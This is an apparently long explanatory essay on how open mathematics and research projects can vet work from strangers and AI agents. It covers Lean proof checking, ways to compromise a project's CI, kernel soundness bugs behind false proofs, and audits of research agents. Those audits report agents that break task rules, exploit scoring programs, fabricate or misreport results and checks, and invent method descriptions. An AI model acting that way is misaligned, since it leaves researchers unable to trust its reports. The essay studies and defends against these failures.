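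General mathematical training may not be enough to judge which comments matter in a Polymath project. Kloumann and colleagues tested whether algorithms could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best algorithms did significantly better than simple baselines and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but the task was hard for both.

Readers also checked the experts' work, and quickly pointed out typos and minor errors in Tao's posts. Pace Nielsen, then an assistant professor, realised that a construction the group was attempting would contradict a known limit on what such methods can prove. A less specialised reader can sometimes catch an error by noticing that a claim would prove more than is possible.

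### Authorship and responsibility for errors

The projects published their papers under the name D.H.J. Polymath, whose initials come from the density Hales-Jewett theorem. According to the polymath blog, nobody could measure each participant's contribution objectively. Each paper linked to a web page where participants listed their names, affiliations and grants.

Members of the Equational Theories Project, a later collaboration led by Tao, reconsidered this model in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming* (Srinivas and Tao, 2024). Mario Carneiro recalled a talk in which the speaker argued that the pseudonym had in practice drawn attention to the famous people leading the projects. He also said that the list of participants was not a permanent record and that some of the blog material was no longer available. Tao agreed that the wiki had no permanent host. He said that many contributors,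 himself included, had been unable to count the papers in internal university reviews. That matters much more to people without permanent jobs. Maynard and Nielsen knew when they joined Polymath8 that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit.

In 2017, a supervisor reported on the polymath blog that two people had published a paper drawing on a project's public discussion without crediting the other participants. Tao, like Gowers in 2009, pointed to the public record, whose timestamps show who had an idea first. The record is a good defence only while the comments remain online.

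Credit affects vetting because it determines who is responsible for errors. Kowalski writes that being formally identified as a Polymath8 participant made him feel a strong need to read the whole paper, and this sense of responsibility led him to check it line by line. Wouter Castryck was uncomfortable being a "coauthor" of a paper he had not understood in every detail. Kowalski thought that a similarly long paper without a strong leader like Tao could have serious errors, because its authors might write their sections separately and none might understand the whole paper.

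Accurate credit also helps people trace a mistake. When the wiki credited Morrison with all the improvements to *k*₀, he asked to change the credit because he had only typed in formulas that Tao had derived. Without that change, anyone who doubted one of those values would have questioned the wrong person. A pseudonym on the finished paper removes this information unless the project keeps a separate record of who wrote and checked each part.

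### A thousand comments a day

Polymath8 had a dozen or two active participants and received about 50 comments a day at its peak. Suppose 12 participants could judge any comment and each spent two hours a day reading, for a total of 24 hours a day. Suppose also that a reader needs five minutes to decide whether a comment deserves a full check, and an hour to do it. If one comment in ten deserves a full check, the average comment takes 11 minutes.

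| Comments per day | Share that need a full check | Reading time needed per day | Share that 12 readers can vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 9 hours | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 183 hours | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 583 hours | 4% |

The last row covers AI agents that write plausible comments, which readers can't dismiss at a glance. The readers would then get through 41 comments a day, fewer than Polymath8 received at its peak. Vetting all 1,000 in a day would take about 290 readers. The reading times are guesses, but to finish in 24 hours, the original group could spend only a minute and a half on each comment.

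Fear of embarrassment helped limit contributions to the original projects. Mathematicians Nielsen knew told him they thought he was brave to take part, and he was surprised at how many people could read his comments, including his mistakes. Philippe Michel described a "vertiginous feeling" that any error would stay online forever. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate, followed the project but didn't post because he felt he had nothing to contribute. Gowers could invite half-formed ideas from everyone because most people held back. An agent feels no such reluctance, and its operator may not either, so an open project would have to limit submissions or find more readers.

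AI models could do some of the reading. *CrowdMath* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on discussions from a Polymath-style programme for school and university students. Experts had traced 164 results through the forum and labelled the role of each post. In 16 of these discussions, somebody claimed a proof that had a significant error. The dataset contains only discussions that ended in a completed result, so it can't show how often errors went unnoticed or good ideas were ignored.

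Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, classified posts by whether they completed a result, made progress, contained an error or identified one. They were right 29–39% of the time, while always answering "result" would have been right 60% of the time. Of the completed results they misjudged, they called 28% erroneous. More than half of those posts came from discussions whose results later appeared in peer-reviewed papers. A project that used these models to reject comments would have lost valid work.

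Some of the mistakes came from misunderstanding the labels. The models often marked a finished result as mere progress because it didn't solve the original problem. Clearer instructions would probably help, and stronger models have appeared since. The same six models did much better at choosing the next post in a discussion from four options, getting 83–88% right. The wrong options came from other discussions, so this largely tested whether the models could tell which post fitted the conversation. A project might therefore use such models to send each comment to the right expert, even if it doesn't trust them to judge the mathematics.

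## What does a proof assistant guarantee, and what must people still read?

Polymath's readers had to judge whether each argument was valid and whether it proved what the project needed. A proof assistant such as Lean can check validity, no matter whether a professor, an amateur or an AI agent wrote the proof. People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, because Lean can't check whether they express what the project's participants meant.

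### How Lean checks a proof

The two lines below are a theorem and its proof. Here *G* is a magma, a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements to give an element of the set.

```
theorem absorb (h : ∀ x y : G, x = x ◇ y) : ∀ x y : G, x = x ◇ (y ◇ x) :=
  fun x y => h x (y ◇ x)
```

The first line is the statement that if x = x ◇ y for all x and y, then x = x ◇ (y ◇ x) for all x and y. The assumption is named h. The second line is the proof term, the object that Lean checks. It takes any x and y and applies h with y ◇ x in place of y, which gives the second equation because h holds for every pair of elements.

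In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type of whole numbers. The kernel, the small core of Lean that makes the final check, works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. If the author had written `h x y` instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because it proves only the original assumption. As with other certificates, the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

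Proof terms for research theorems are usually too long to write by hand, so authors use tactics, which are programs that build the terms. Some tactics are complicated and have bugs, but this rarely matters because the kernel normally rejects the terms that a faulty tactic produces.

The kernel accepts a few axioms without proof, and Lean has three standard ones. A dishonest contributor could add another that asserts the desired result, and a careless one could leave in the placeholder `sorry`, which lets an unfinished proof compile. Both show up when a reviewer runs Lean's built-in command to list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

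A proof assistant's guarantee also depends on its logic being free of contradictions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on work by Werner and Carneiro, which showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if the same is true of standard set theory plus an axiom that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. A mathematician who accepts that set theory therefore has no reason to distrust Lean's logic, although the program that implements it may still have bugs.

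### Twenty-two million problems

The theorem above is one of the problems that the Equational Theories Project set out to solve. Tao launched the project in September 2024 to find out whether strangers could do new mathematics together if Lean checked their work. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account.

The project studied equational laws, which are identities such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation ◇ at most four times, not counting trivial variations. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The project aimed to decide whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair of different laws from this set, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 problems.

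A contributor proves an implication by deriving the second law from the first, or refutes it by finding a magma that satisfies only the first. For example, the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, does not imply the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. On a set of two elements, let x ◇ y always equal x. Both sides of the associative law then equal x, but swapping the two elements in a product changes the result.

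Human moderators like Polymath's could not have reviewed so many statements, and even Lean could not compile a separate theorem for each in a reasonable time. But many answers follow from others. For example, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Bolan and colleagues report that the project needed formal proofs of only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, or 2.7% of the total. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest from these. The complete set of answers therefore depends on those programs as well as on the kernel, although anyone can rerun them or write their own.

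About 37% of the implications were true. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs without human help, could prove all the true ones that needed a direct proof. Contributors proved a very small number by hand. Programs also tested every magma with up to four elements, and 524 of these were enough to refute about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. The search took 165 hours of processor time.

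In slides for a September 2025 talk, Bolan and colleagues say that these and other simple methods left only about a thousand of the 22 million problems unsolved. The contributors then developed new methods, several of which they could automate. About two dozen refutations needed their own constructions. The hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

According to the slides, contributors completed the graph of implications within three months of settling on a way of working. The project reached its goal, with formal proofs, on 14 April 2025, less than seven months after it began. Formalising the most difficult arguments probably took the extra time.

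Automated provers have since done even better. In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) found that the prover Vampire can prove every true implication and refute the vast majority of the false ones. In a thread on the Lean community's forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), he put the number left unsolved at 1,030. However, Vampire refutes some implications by making every possible deduction without reaching the second law, and there is no immediate way to turn this into a Lean proof. A project that requires Lean proofs would still have to find one for each of these refutations, even if they are all correct.

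Language models played only a small part in the project, helping to write code for its websites and complete lines of Lean. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules for a law, and the rules settled every implication from that law once contributors had formally verified them. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so agents could probably do far more of the work in a similar project now, and the procedure for accepting their work would not have to change.

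### From a claim to a theorem

More than 50 people contributed, and most did not know each other. The project organised their work as follows:

1. An organiser posted a task in the project's public repository, often after a discussion on the forum.
2. A contributor claimed the task by commenting on it. A script made sure that only one person could hold a task at a time.
3. The contributor submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's files that a maintainer can accept or refuse.
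4. Continuous integration (CI), a system that automatically builds and tests every proposed change, compiled the proofs and ran additional checkers. People also reviewed the request.
5. If everything was in order, the change became part of the project.

Projects that formalise a known proof usually begin with a blueprint, a readable document that breaks the proof into small lemmas and links each to its Lean version, so volunteers can see which parts remain. The Equational Theories Project had no known proofs to break up, so its contributors wrote the blueprint as they went. They used it mainly for the harder arguments, and the person who found a proof could leave someone else to formalise it.

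The Equational Theories Project kept a separate count of "conjectured" results, claims by people or programs that Lean had not yet verified. A result became "proven" only when Lean accepted it. This let the project use unverified work without confusing it with theorems. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thread from the project's first week, Aaron Hill suggested treating Vampire's output as a list of implications to prove in Lean later. Polymath8 marked unverified results with question marks, but an expert had to remove them.

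Maintainers still had to answer newcomers, create tasks, repair the scripts, and review definitions and code. Tao ran the project without funding and, in October 2024, thought that volunteers probably could not manage one twice as large. Bolan and colleagues recommend appointing maintainers before a project opens. They had too few at first, so they accepted some poor design choices that later became hard to undo.

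### Weak points around the kernel

In October 2024, Tao suggested that participants look for ways "a glitchy AI" or a mischievous person could compromise the project. Nearly all the weaknesses they found were outside the kernel. The table lists the main ones with remedies from the discussion, the project's later practice and newer Lean tools.

| Weak point | Remedy |
|---|---|
| CI compiles only the files that the main file imports, so it may never check a new file | Make CI confirm that the main file imports everything, or set the build to compile every file |
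| A contributor adds an axiom that assumes the result | List the axioms behind each theorem and refuse any outside a short approved list |
| A pull request changes the CI scripts that are supposed to check it | Review such changes separately, and repeat the check with scripts and computers the contributor can't alter |
| A pull request adds 100,000 lines, which nobody can read | Leave the proofs to the kernel and read only the statements and definitions |
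| The project bans someone whose work others have built on | Remove the work if this is practical; otherwise keep it and explain why |

The first weakness could easily arise by accident. As Srinivas and Tao discuss, a maintainer might accept a file that nothing imports. CI would pass, and readers would assume that Lean had checked the file.

The project also banned a tactic called `native_decide`, which lets Lean's compiler calculate an answer without the kernel checking each step. This is much faster, but a bug in the compiler could produce a false theorem. Lean also lets programs add unchecked results to its working memory, so the CI replayed every result through the kernel from the beginning and ran a second checker called lean4lean.

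A change to the CI is more dangerous than a faulty proof because it can let through any number of faulty proofs. Srinivas listed poor reviews and the lack of checks for suspicious changes among the risks. Reviews help, but a reviewer reading hundreds of routine changes may miss one altered line. The project is safer if it rechecks the finished proofs on its own computer, using instructions that no pull request can edit.

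For very large additions, the project used compact theorems called `Facts`. One might state that a particular six-element magma satisfies some laws and fails others, which refutes many implications at once. Anyone who understands what `Facts` means can read the statement without looking at the proof. Srinivas said that when an addition had 100,000 lines, he could be sure only that the project had included and built them properly. That is enough to trust the proofs, as long as somebody has read the definitions.

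Tao said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that he would remove a banned contributor's work if that took little or medium effort, and otherwise keep it with a public explanation. He suggested listing the person as a former contributor but not as an author of the paper. Volunteer computing projects have reason to discard the other results of a contributor caught cheating. But a Lean proof is equally reliable whoever wrote it, so a project that uses Lean can decide on ethical and practical grounds whether to keep a banned contributor's work.

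### False proofs that Lean accepted

Lean's kernel can have bugs too. The serious ones are soundness bugs, which let somebody prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug can be used to "prove" anything. In 2025, Bolan and colleagues described these bugs as rare. In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several within a few weeks.

Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which already gave the attacker simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect the check that Lean recommends for possibly dishonest proofs.

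Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. He writes that his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report on 28 July. Ordinary use of Lean would not have triggered the bug, because a contributor had to bypass Lean's usual front end. However, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, an attacker could use it even against the recommended check.

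The false disproof also passed nanoda, a kernel that a different programmer wrote in another language. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the version Kumar used had a different one, which its developer had recently fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, uses this case to question the value of independent checkers. He knows of none that has caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel, and he objects that storing proofs for a second checker is a burden when that checker can fail too. De Moura replies that the attack needed two separate bugs and that an up-to-date version of nanoda, an external checker, would have stopped it. Lean's August 2026 release notes also mention soundness bugs that could defeat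 the recommended check unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Both have a point. As with replication, a second kernel protects better against accidental errors than against an attacker, who needs only one invalid proof that both kernels accept. It also protects less if it copies the first kernel's design. Lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

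Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying a very short, meaningless proof as correct because of a bug in a basic text-handling function. The security company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Lean 4.35, released in October, makes independent checking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox. A stricter setting runs four more kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in Lean's compiler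 could still make con-leche fail, so the developers used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure.

These checks take little computing. Con-leche can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. A project can therefore run several kernels on every contribution and recheck its entire record whenever someone finds a bug. This is an advantage over human review, since nobody would reread every accepted paper after finding that one referee had been careless.

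People can also look at how a surprising proof works. A LessWrong post, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, notes that anyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. Its author is still betting that, within a year, a false Lean proof will pass both AI and human review.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel would accept a correct proof of a statement that nobody meant to make. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If somebody translated this into Lean but forgot the word "positive", the equation 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute the formal version, and Lean would correctly accept the refutation. An agent searching for anything the kernel will accept would find this refutation long before it found a proof of the real theorem.

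Mathematicians call this a misformalisation, and the Equational Theories Project had to deal with several. It is still unknown whether law 677 implies law 255 for finite magmas. Contributors more than once "proved" that it does, because they had entered the problem incorrectly into an automated prover. Bolan and colleagues illustrate this kind of mistake with a fact about finite magmas that contributors wanted the prover to assume. Fix an element x and multiply every element by it on the right. The products are all different exactly when they include every element.

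The condition that the products are all different is "for all x, y and z, if y ◇ x = z ◇ x, then y = z". One misplaced pair of brackets changes it to "if y ◇ x = z ◇ x for all x, y and z, then any two elements are equal". The "if" part is now false in almost every magma, which makes the whole statement automatically true. The prover would then conclude that the products always include every element, which is a much stronger assumption than the contributors intended and one that many finite magmas don't satisfy. A proof that uses it can be valid at every step and still leave the original question open.

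The automated checks described above might not reveal such a mistake. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six deceptive Lean files, five of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. An ordinary build accepted all six. Listing the axioms exposed two, and replaying the proofs exposed a third. The other three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel. Only someone who read the statements and definitions could tell what was wrong with them.

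A related problem arises when an AI model translates a written proof into Lean and replaces a faulty step with a different argument without reporting the change. The kernel may then accept the Lean proof even though the written one is wrong. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and concludes that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. But when the two proofs differ, the Lean proof is no evidence that the written argument is correct, and a mathematician who reuses a step from the written version could be relying on a mistake.

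Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. By their measure, the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No automatic translator can therefore come with a complete guarantee. But the result covers all possible texts, so a project can't use it to estimate how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary theorem.

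### How to review a statement

Checking a theorem's statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. The proof that law 1729 does not imply law 817 took more than 4,000 lines of Lean, but the statement fits on one line. To understand it, a reviewer needs only the definitions of a magma, the two laws and implication.

The safest arrangement is for the project to write the statement itself and accept only proofs from contributors. Lean's recommended tool for this, comparator, checks that a submission proves the exact statement in a challenge file and uses only permitted axioms. SAIR's *stage2-judge*, the repository for a contest based on the Equational Theories Project, similarly supplies both the problems in Lean and the tools for judging entries, so contestants cannot change the problems.

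Projects can also reuse a small number of definitions. In the Equational Theories Project, almost 600,000 formal results depended on one definition of a magma and one numbered list of laws. Contributors entered each law with a special command, which produced two versions of it in Lean and a proof connecting them. A reviewer who understood these definitions could read any of the results.

New definitions need more care. Reviewers can ask for proofs of simple facts that should follow from them, such as that 2 is prime and 1 is not for a definition of a prime number. They can also ask for an example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions. If the assumptions contradict each other, no such example exists, and the theorem is true but has no content. These tests catch many mistakes, but somebody who knows the subject still has to decide which facts to test.

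Magmas are unusually easy to define. When volunteers formalised a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, they spent a lot of effort in the first few days deciding how to express entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in Lean. Bolan and colleagues warn in their slides that a project in mathematical analysis would be even harder, because Lean has limited support for the approximate estimates that analysts use. In such subjects, people would have to review more definitions for each theorem, so Lean would save them less time.

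### Is a checked proof enough?

A shared library needs more than true theorems. Its definitions have to work together, and other people have to be able to find, reuse and repair the proofs. For instance, contributors to the Equational Theories Project developed a theory of free magmas before they realised that Mathlib already had one. The kernel accepted the duplicate, but a library full of duplicates would be hard to use.

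Mathlib's maintainers review contributions for this kind of quality, and they have limited time. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman writes that the pool of open pull requests is growing, partly because of AI coding tools. The blog discusses "merely true", a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin to send AI-generated contributions to a separate library. The name suggests that results there would need to be correct but not well written. A separate library would keep Mathlib's reviewers from being swamped, but somebody would still need to read its statements, or it could fill up with correct proofs of useless or misleading theorems.

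Some mathematicians want AI companies to do much more than supply a checked proof. After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, AGMAI ran a survey on how AI companies should release their results and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the group's recommendations based on that survey.

AGMAI distinguishes between papers that a mathematician fully understands and papers that nobody understands yet. The first kind should go through the usual process of preprints, peer review and talks. For the second kind, the group asks companies to:

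- search the literature and credit earlier sources of the same ideas;
- write each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper;
- deposit it in a scholarly archive that no AI company controls;
- formalise it as far as possible, with a challenge file for comparator;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- explain how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve;
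- help to pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it.

When people only want to use a result, it is reasonable to accept a checked proof of the right statement as enough. Nobody has read most of the Equational Theories Project's formal proofs, and reading them would hardly make anyone more confident in the answers. Requiring a person to understand each proof would have made the project impossible.

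But Bolan and colleagues suspect that, by using automated provers so early in the project, they missed more interesting proofs that people could have learned from. For one law, contributors developed a sophisticated theory to settle questions that they later answered with small finite examples, and they would never have developed the theory if they had found the examples first. Understanding a proof also helps protect against errors in the statement, since a person who follows the argument may notice that it works only because a definition is wrong.

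The two positions conflict less than they seem to. AGMAI recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible, even if nobody understands them yet, and then support the work of understanding them. An open project could do something similar by accepting a formal proof once a person has approved its statement, and recording separately whether anybody has understood the argument. Users could then rely on the theorem immediately, and mathematicians could see which proofs still needed explaining.

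Open projects will find it harder to get contributors to pay for that work. AGMAI's recommendations are aimed at large companies, whereas an agent's operator may be anonymous or have no money. A project can still require the cheaper items on the list, such as a literature search, a readable explanation and the name of the model. It should treat the explanation as a separate contribution, because Lean checks the formal proof but not the text that comes with it.

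## How can a project check an experiment run by an AI agent?

Lean can check a proof from the file alone, but an experiment's result also depends on the data, the analysis, the computer and the random choices made during the run. The obvious check is to rerun the agent's code and see whether the result is the same. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested that an open project could use this check to accept experiments from strangers' agents.

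### Ten thousand experiments and one rerun

Karpathy's autoresearch, which VentureBeat describes as a 630-line script, lets an AI agent experiment with training a small language model. adlrocha explains the procedure in *Auto-research*. One file prepares the data and sets the scoring rules, and the agent may not change it. The agent edits a second file, which contains the model and the training procedure, and then trains the model for exactly five minutes. It keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it if not, then tries another. It can run about a hundred experiments in a night.

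The score is the number of bits per byte (BPB) that the model needs to encode the validation data, a set of texts kept out of its training. A lower score is better. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a larger model by 11%.

Karpathy then wanted many agents to work together, "SETI@home style". In the 2026 No Priors podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he described an untrusted pool of workers who search for improvements and a trusted pool that checks them. A contributor might try 10,000 ideas, but the project would test only the one the contributor said worked. At five minutes per experiment, the search would take 35 days on one machine and the check would take five minutes.

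The comparison with SETI@home is loose, since checking a SETI@home job took as much computing as doing it. Karpathy's plan saves computing because the project never checks the 9,999 failures. Skipping those checks does no harm as long as nobody relies on the reports of failure.

### autoresearch@home

Other developers built such a project, autoresearch@home, within days. Austin Baggio, one of them, described it as open to any agent on the internet. An agent reads the best result so far, changes the training file, runs the experiment on its owner's graphics processor and publishes the outcome in a shared memory. When a result beats the record, the other agents start from it.

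According to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*, the project grew from 13 agents to more than 80 in four days. One agent ran 188 experiments in a day, while another wrote 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested. The largest gain listed, 0.007 bits per byte, came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), which let the model make twice as many adjustments in five minutes. Changes to the model's starting values and similar details gained about 0.004, while adding layers made the score worse because the model trained more slowly.

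Nobody assigned agents to check results, but some began rerunning other agents' experiments and others worked on the statistics. In *Show HN*, Baggio (writing as austinbaggio, 2026) argued that the hard part of verification was already solved because every result came with its source code and a deterministic score. A reader in the same discussion reported that the links to the code led to missing pages.

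The score is also less reproducible than Baggio suggested. A faster processor completes more training in five minutes, so the same code will usually score better on it. A project can deal with this by comparing the old and new versions on the same machine. researchcloud's *Multiplayer autoresearch*, a small project with a similar design, scores programs for factoring numbers by how much faster they are than a reference program. Its server reruns every submission.

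The shared memory at autoresearch@home also records failed experiments so that agents don't repeat them. This saves computing time but gives agents little reason to rerun a failure. An agent that wrongly reports that a good idea failed, by mistake or on purpose, could steer all the others away from it. SETI@home had a similar problem with work units that volunteers reported as empty. A project could rerun a random sample of the reported failures to check them.

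### The luckiest of many scores

Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting values. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same code can get a different score with a different seed. One agent at autoresearch@home ran 100 experiments with different seeds and found that the scores varied by about 0.002 BPB. Many of the reported gains may therefore have been due to luck.

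If the standard deviation is 0.002 and the scores follow a normal distribution, an agent that tries 10,000 useless changes and reports the best will show a gain of about 3.9 standard deviations, or nearly 0.008 BPB. The best of 2,300 useless changes would show a gain of about 0.007 BPB, as large as the biggest gain on the project's list.

That gain may still be real. Halving the batch size was also the biggest improvement in an earlier autoresearch session that adlrocha describes, and the same change is unlikely to rank first twice by chance. Smaller gains that only one agent has measured are much less certain.

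A lucky record also makes real progress harder to recognise. Suppose the project accepts a useless change because luck improved its score by 0.007 BPB. A later change that improves the original model by 0.003 BPB then has only about a 2% chance of beating that record in a single run, so the project would probably reject it.

Rerunning the code with a new random seed removes the gain that came from the agent picking a change that happened to score well with the old seed. A useless change will then show no gain on average, but in any single rerun it still has an even chance of beating the old version's average score. The project therefore has to decide before the rerun what the smallest gain it will accept is, and it may need to repeat the run.

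For example, suppose a project wants to accept gains of 0.003 BPB and reject useless changes. It has already measured the old version's average accurately, and it accepts a change if the average gain over its reruns is at least 0.0015.

| Reruns, each with a new seed | Chance of accepting a useless change | Chance of refusing a real gain of 0.003 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 5 minutes |
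| 4 | 7% | 7% | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 45 minutes |
| 16 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 80 minutes |

Even 16 reruns take very little time compared with the 35-day search. But a project that reruns each change nine times will accept about 12 of every 1,000 useless changes, so it should use more reruns or a higher threshold as submissions increase. It must also choose the seeds itself. If the seed is in the file that the agent edits, the agent can try many seeds and keep a lucky one, and every rerun will reproduce its score.

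Repeated runs are just as necessary for judging the agents. *research loops* describes a test that ran the autoresearch loop ten times for each condition and included random changes for comparison. One model, GPT-5.3 Codex, did worse than the random changes.

### Why the project needs fresh data

Rerunning an experiment with new seeds can't expose a change that suits only the validation data. Suppose the validation texts include a lot of computer code. A change that makes the model better at predicting code and worse at everything else will score well with any seed. An agent that makes thousands of attempts will find such changes and keep them, as it would with flaws in a verifier. This is overfitting, and adlrocha reports that Karpathy acknowledged the risk. The risk increases when many agents share the work if they all choose their changes by the scores on the same texts.

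To detect overfitting, the project has to score the old and new versions on data that played no part in the search. These data lose their value as agents learn how their changes score on them. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, part of *the machine in the lab*, says in its summary, "Evidence cannot independently confirm the claim it helped shape." A project can make its held-out data last longer by testing only changes that have passed the reruns, limiting each agent's attempts and announcing only whether a change passed. For a language model, it can also use text people wrote after the agent submitted its code. Fresh data are much harder to get in a field such as medicine.

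Another good test is to try a change in a new setting. The 11% speed-up on a larger model is evidence that some of Karpathy's 20 improvements were real, since gains from luck or overfitting would probably not have carried over. But that test combined all 20, so some may do nothing. adlrocha notes that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next.

Other contributors may provide such tests when they build on a result. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk about Aiden, an agent that ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days for an open competition. At least ten of Aiden's contributions passed the host's review and had at least ten citations each from other contributions. The next-highest contributor, a human, had at least seven contributions with at least seven citations each. Reuse is useful evidence if people rerun a change before building on it, but a citation alone doesn't show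 that they did.

### What audits of research agents found

Agents can do valuable experimental work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. But agents' reports on their own experiments are often unreliable.

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five AI systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computing, such as reducing the cost of sending data through cloud networks. The audit made four checks:

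- It reran the submitted code with the official scoring program and compared the score with the one in the paper, allowing for noise.
- It looked for code that broke the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program.
- It searched academic databases for every reference.
- It compared the method described in the paper with the code.

Language models judged whether any rules were broken and whether the code matched the method, taking the majority vote over several runs. People confirmed all the problems flagged by the first three checks and a sample of the judgements on methods.

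| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that don't exist | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
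| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The audit excluded one of the five problems from the score check because its score depends on the speed of the computer. The most common cause of AI Scientist v2's other failures was that its writing stage received scores from every stage of the research and reported the best one, even if it belonged to a program other than the one submitted. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs needed files that were missing from the submission. Its writing stage had no access to the program's logic, so it invented descriptions of the method. A DeepScientist paper treated a higher cost as better and presented the worst result as the best.

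ScientistOne's developers designed both the audit and a system meant to pass it, so the other systems' failures are more informative than ScientistOne's lead. The developers advise against comparing AI Scientist v2 with the others on rule-breaking and methods, because its design was poorly suited to the tasks. The audit also missed at least one problem, a DeepScientist program that moved values between table columns to raise its score. Only two of the five judging runs flagged it.

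*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) cites two studies that found similar problems. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 test, 80% of agent runs produced fabricated or invalid experimental results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which covered more than 25,000 runs, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records. One agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting it. The choice of language model explained 41.4% of the variation in outcomes in that study and the software around the model only 1.5%, so better models may help more than better instructions.

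Stronger models still make such mistakes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had completed all its planned experiments. The program reported 41 out of 41, but the agent had built it from an incomplete schedule, and four experiments were missing. *Position* (2026) describes an agent choosing a way to tell particles apart. The agent rejected a false hint that the researchers had planted, but then defended its choice with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

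### Building an evidence trail

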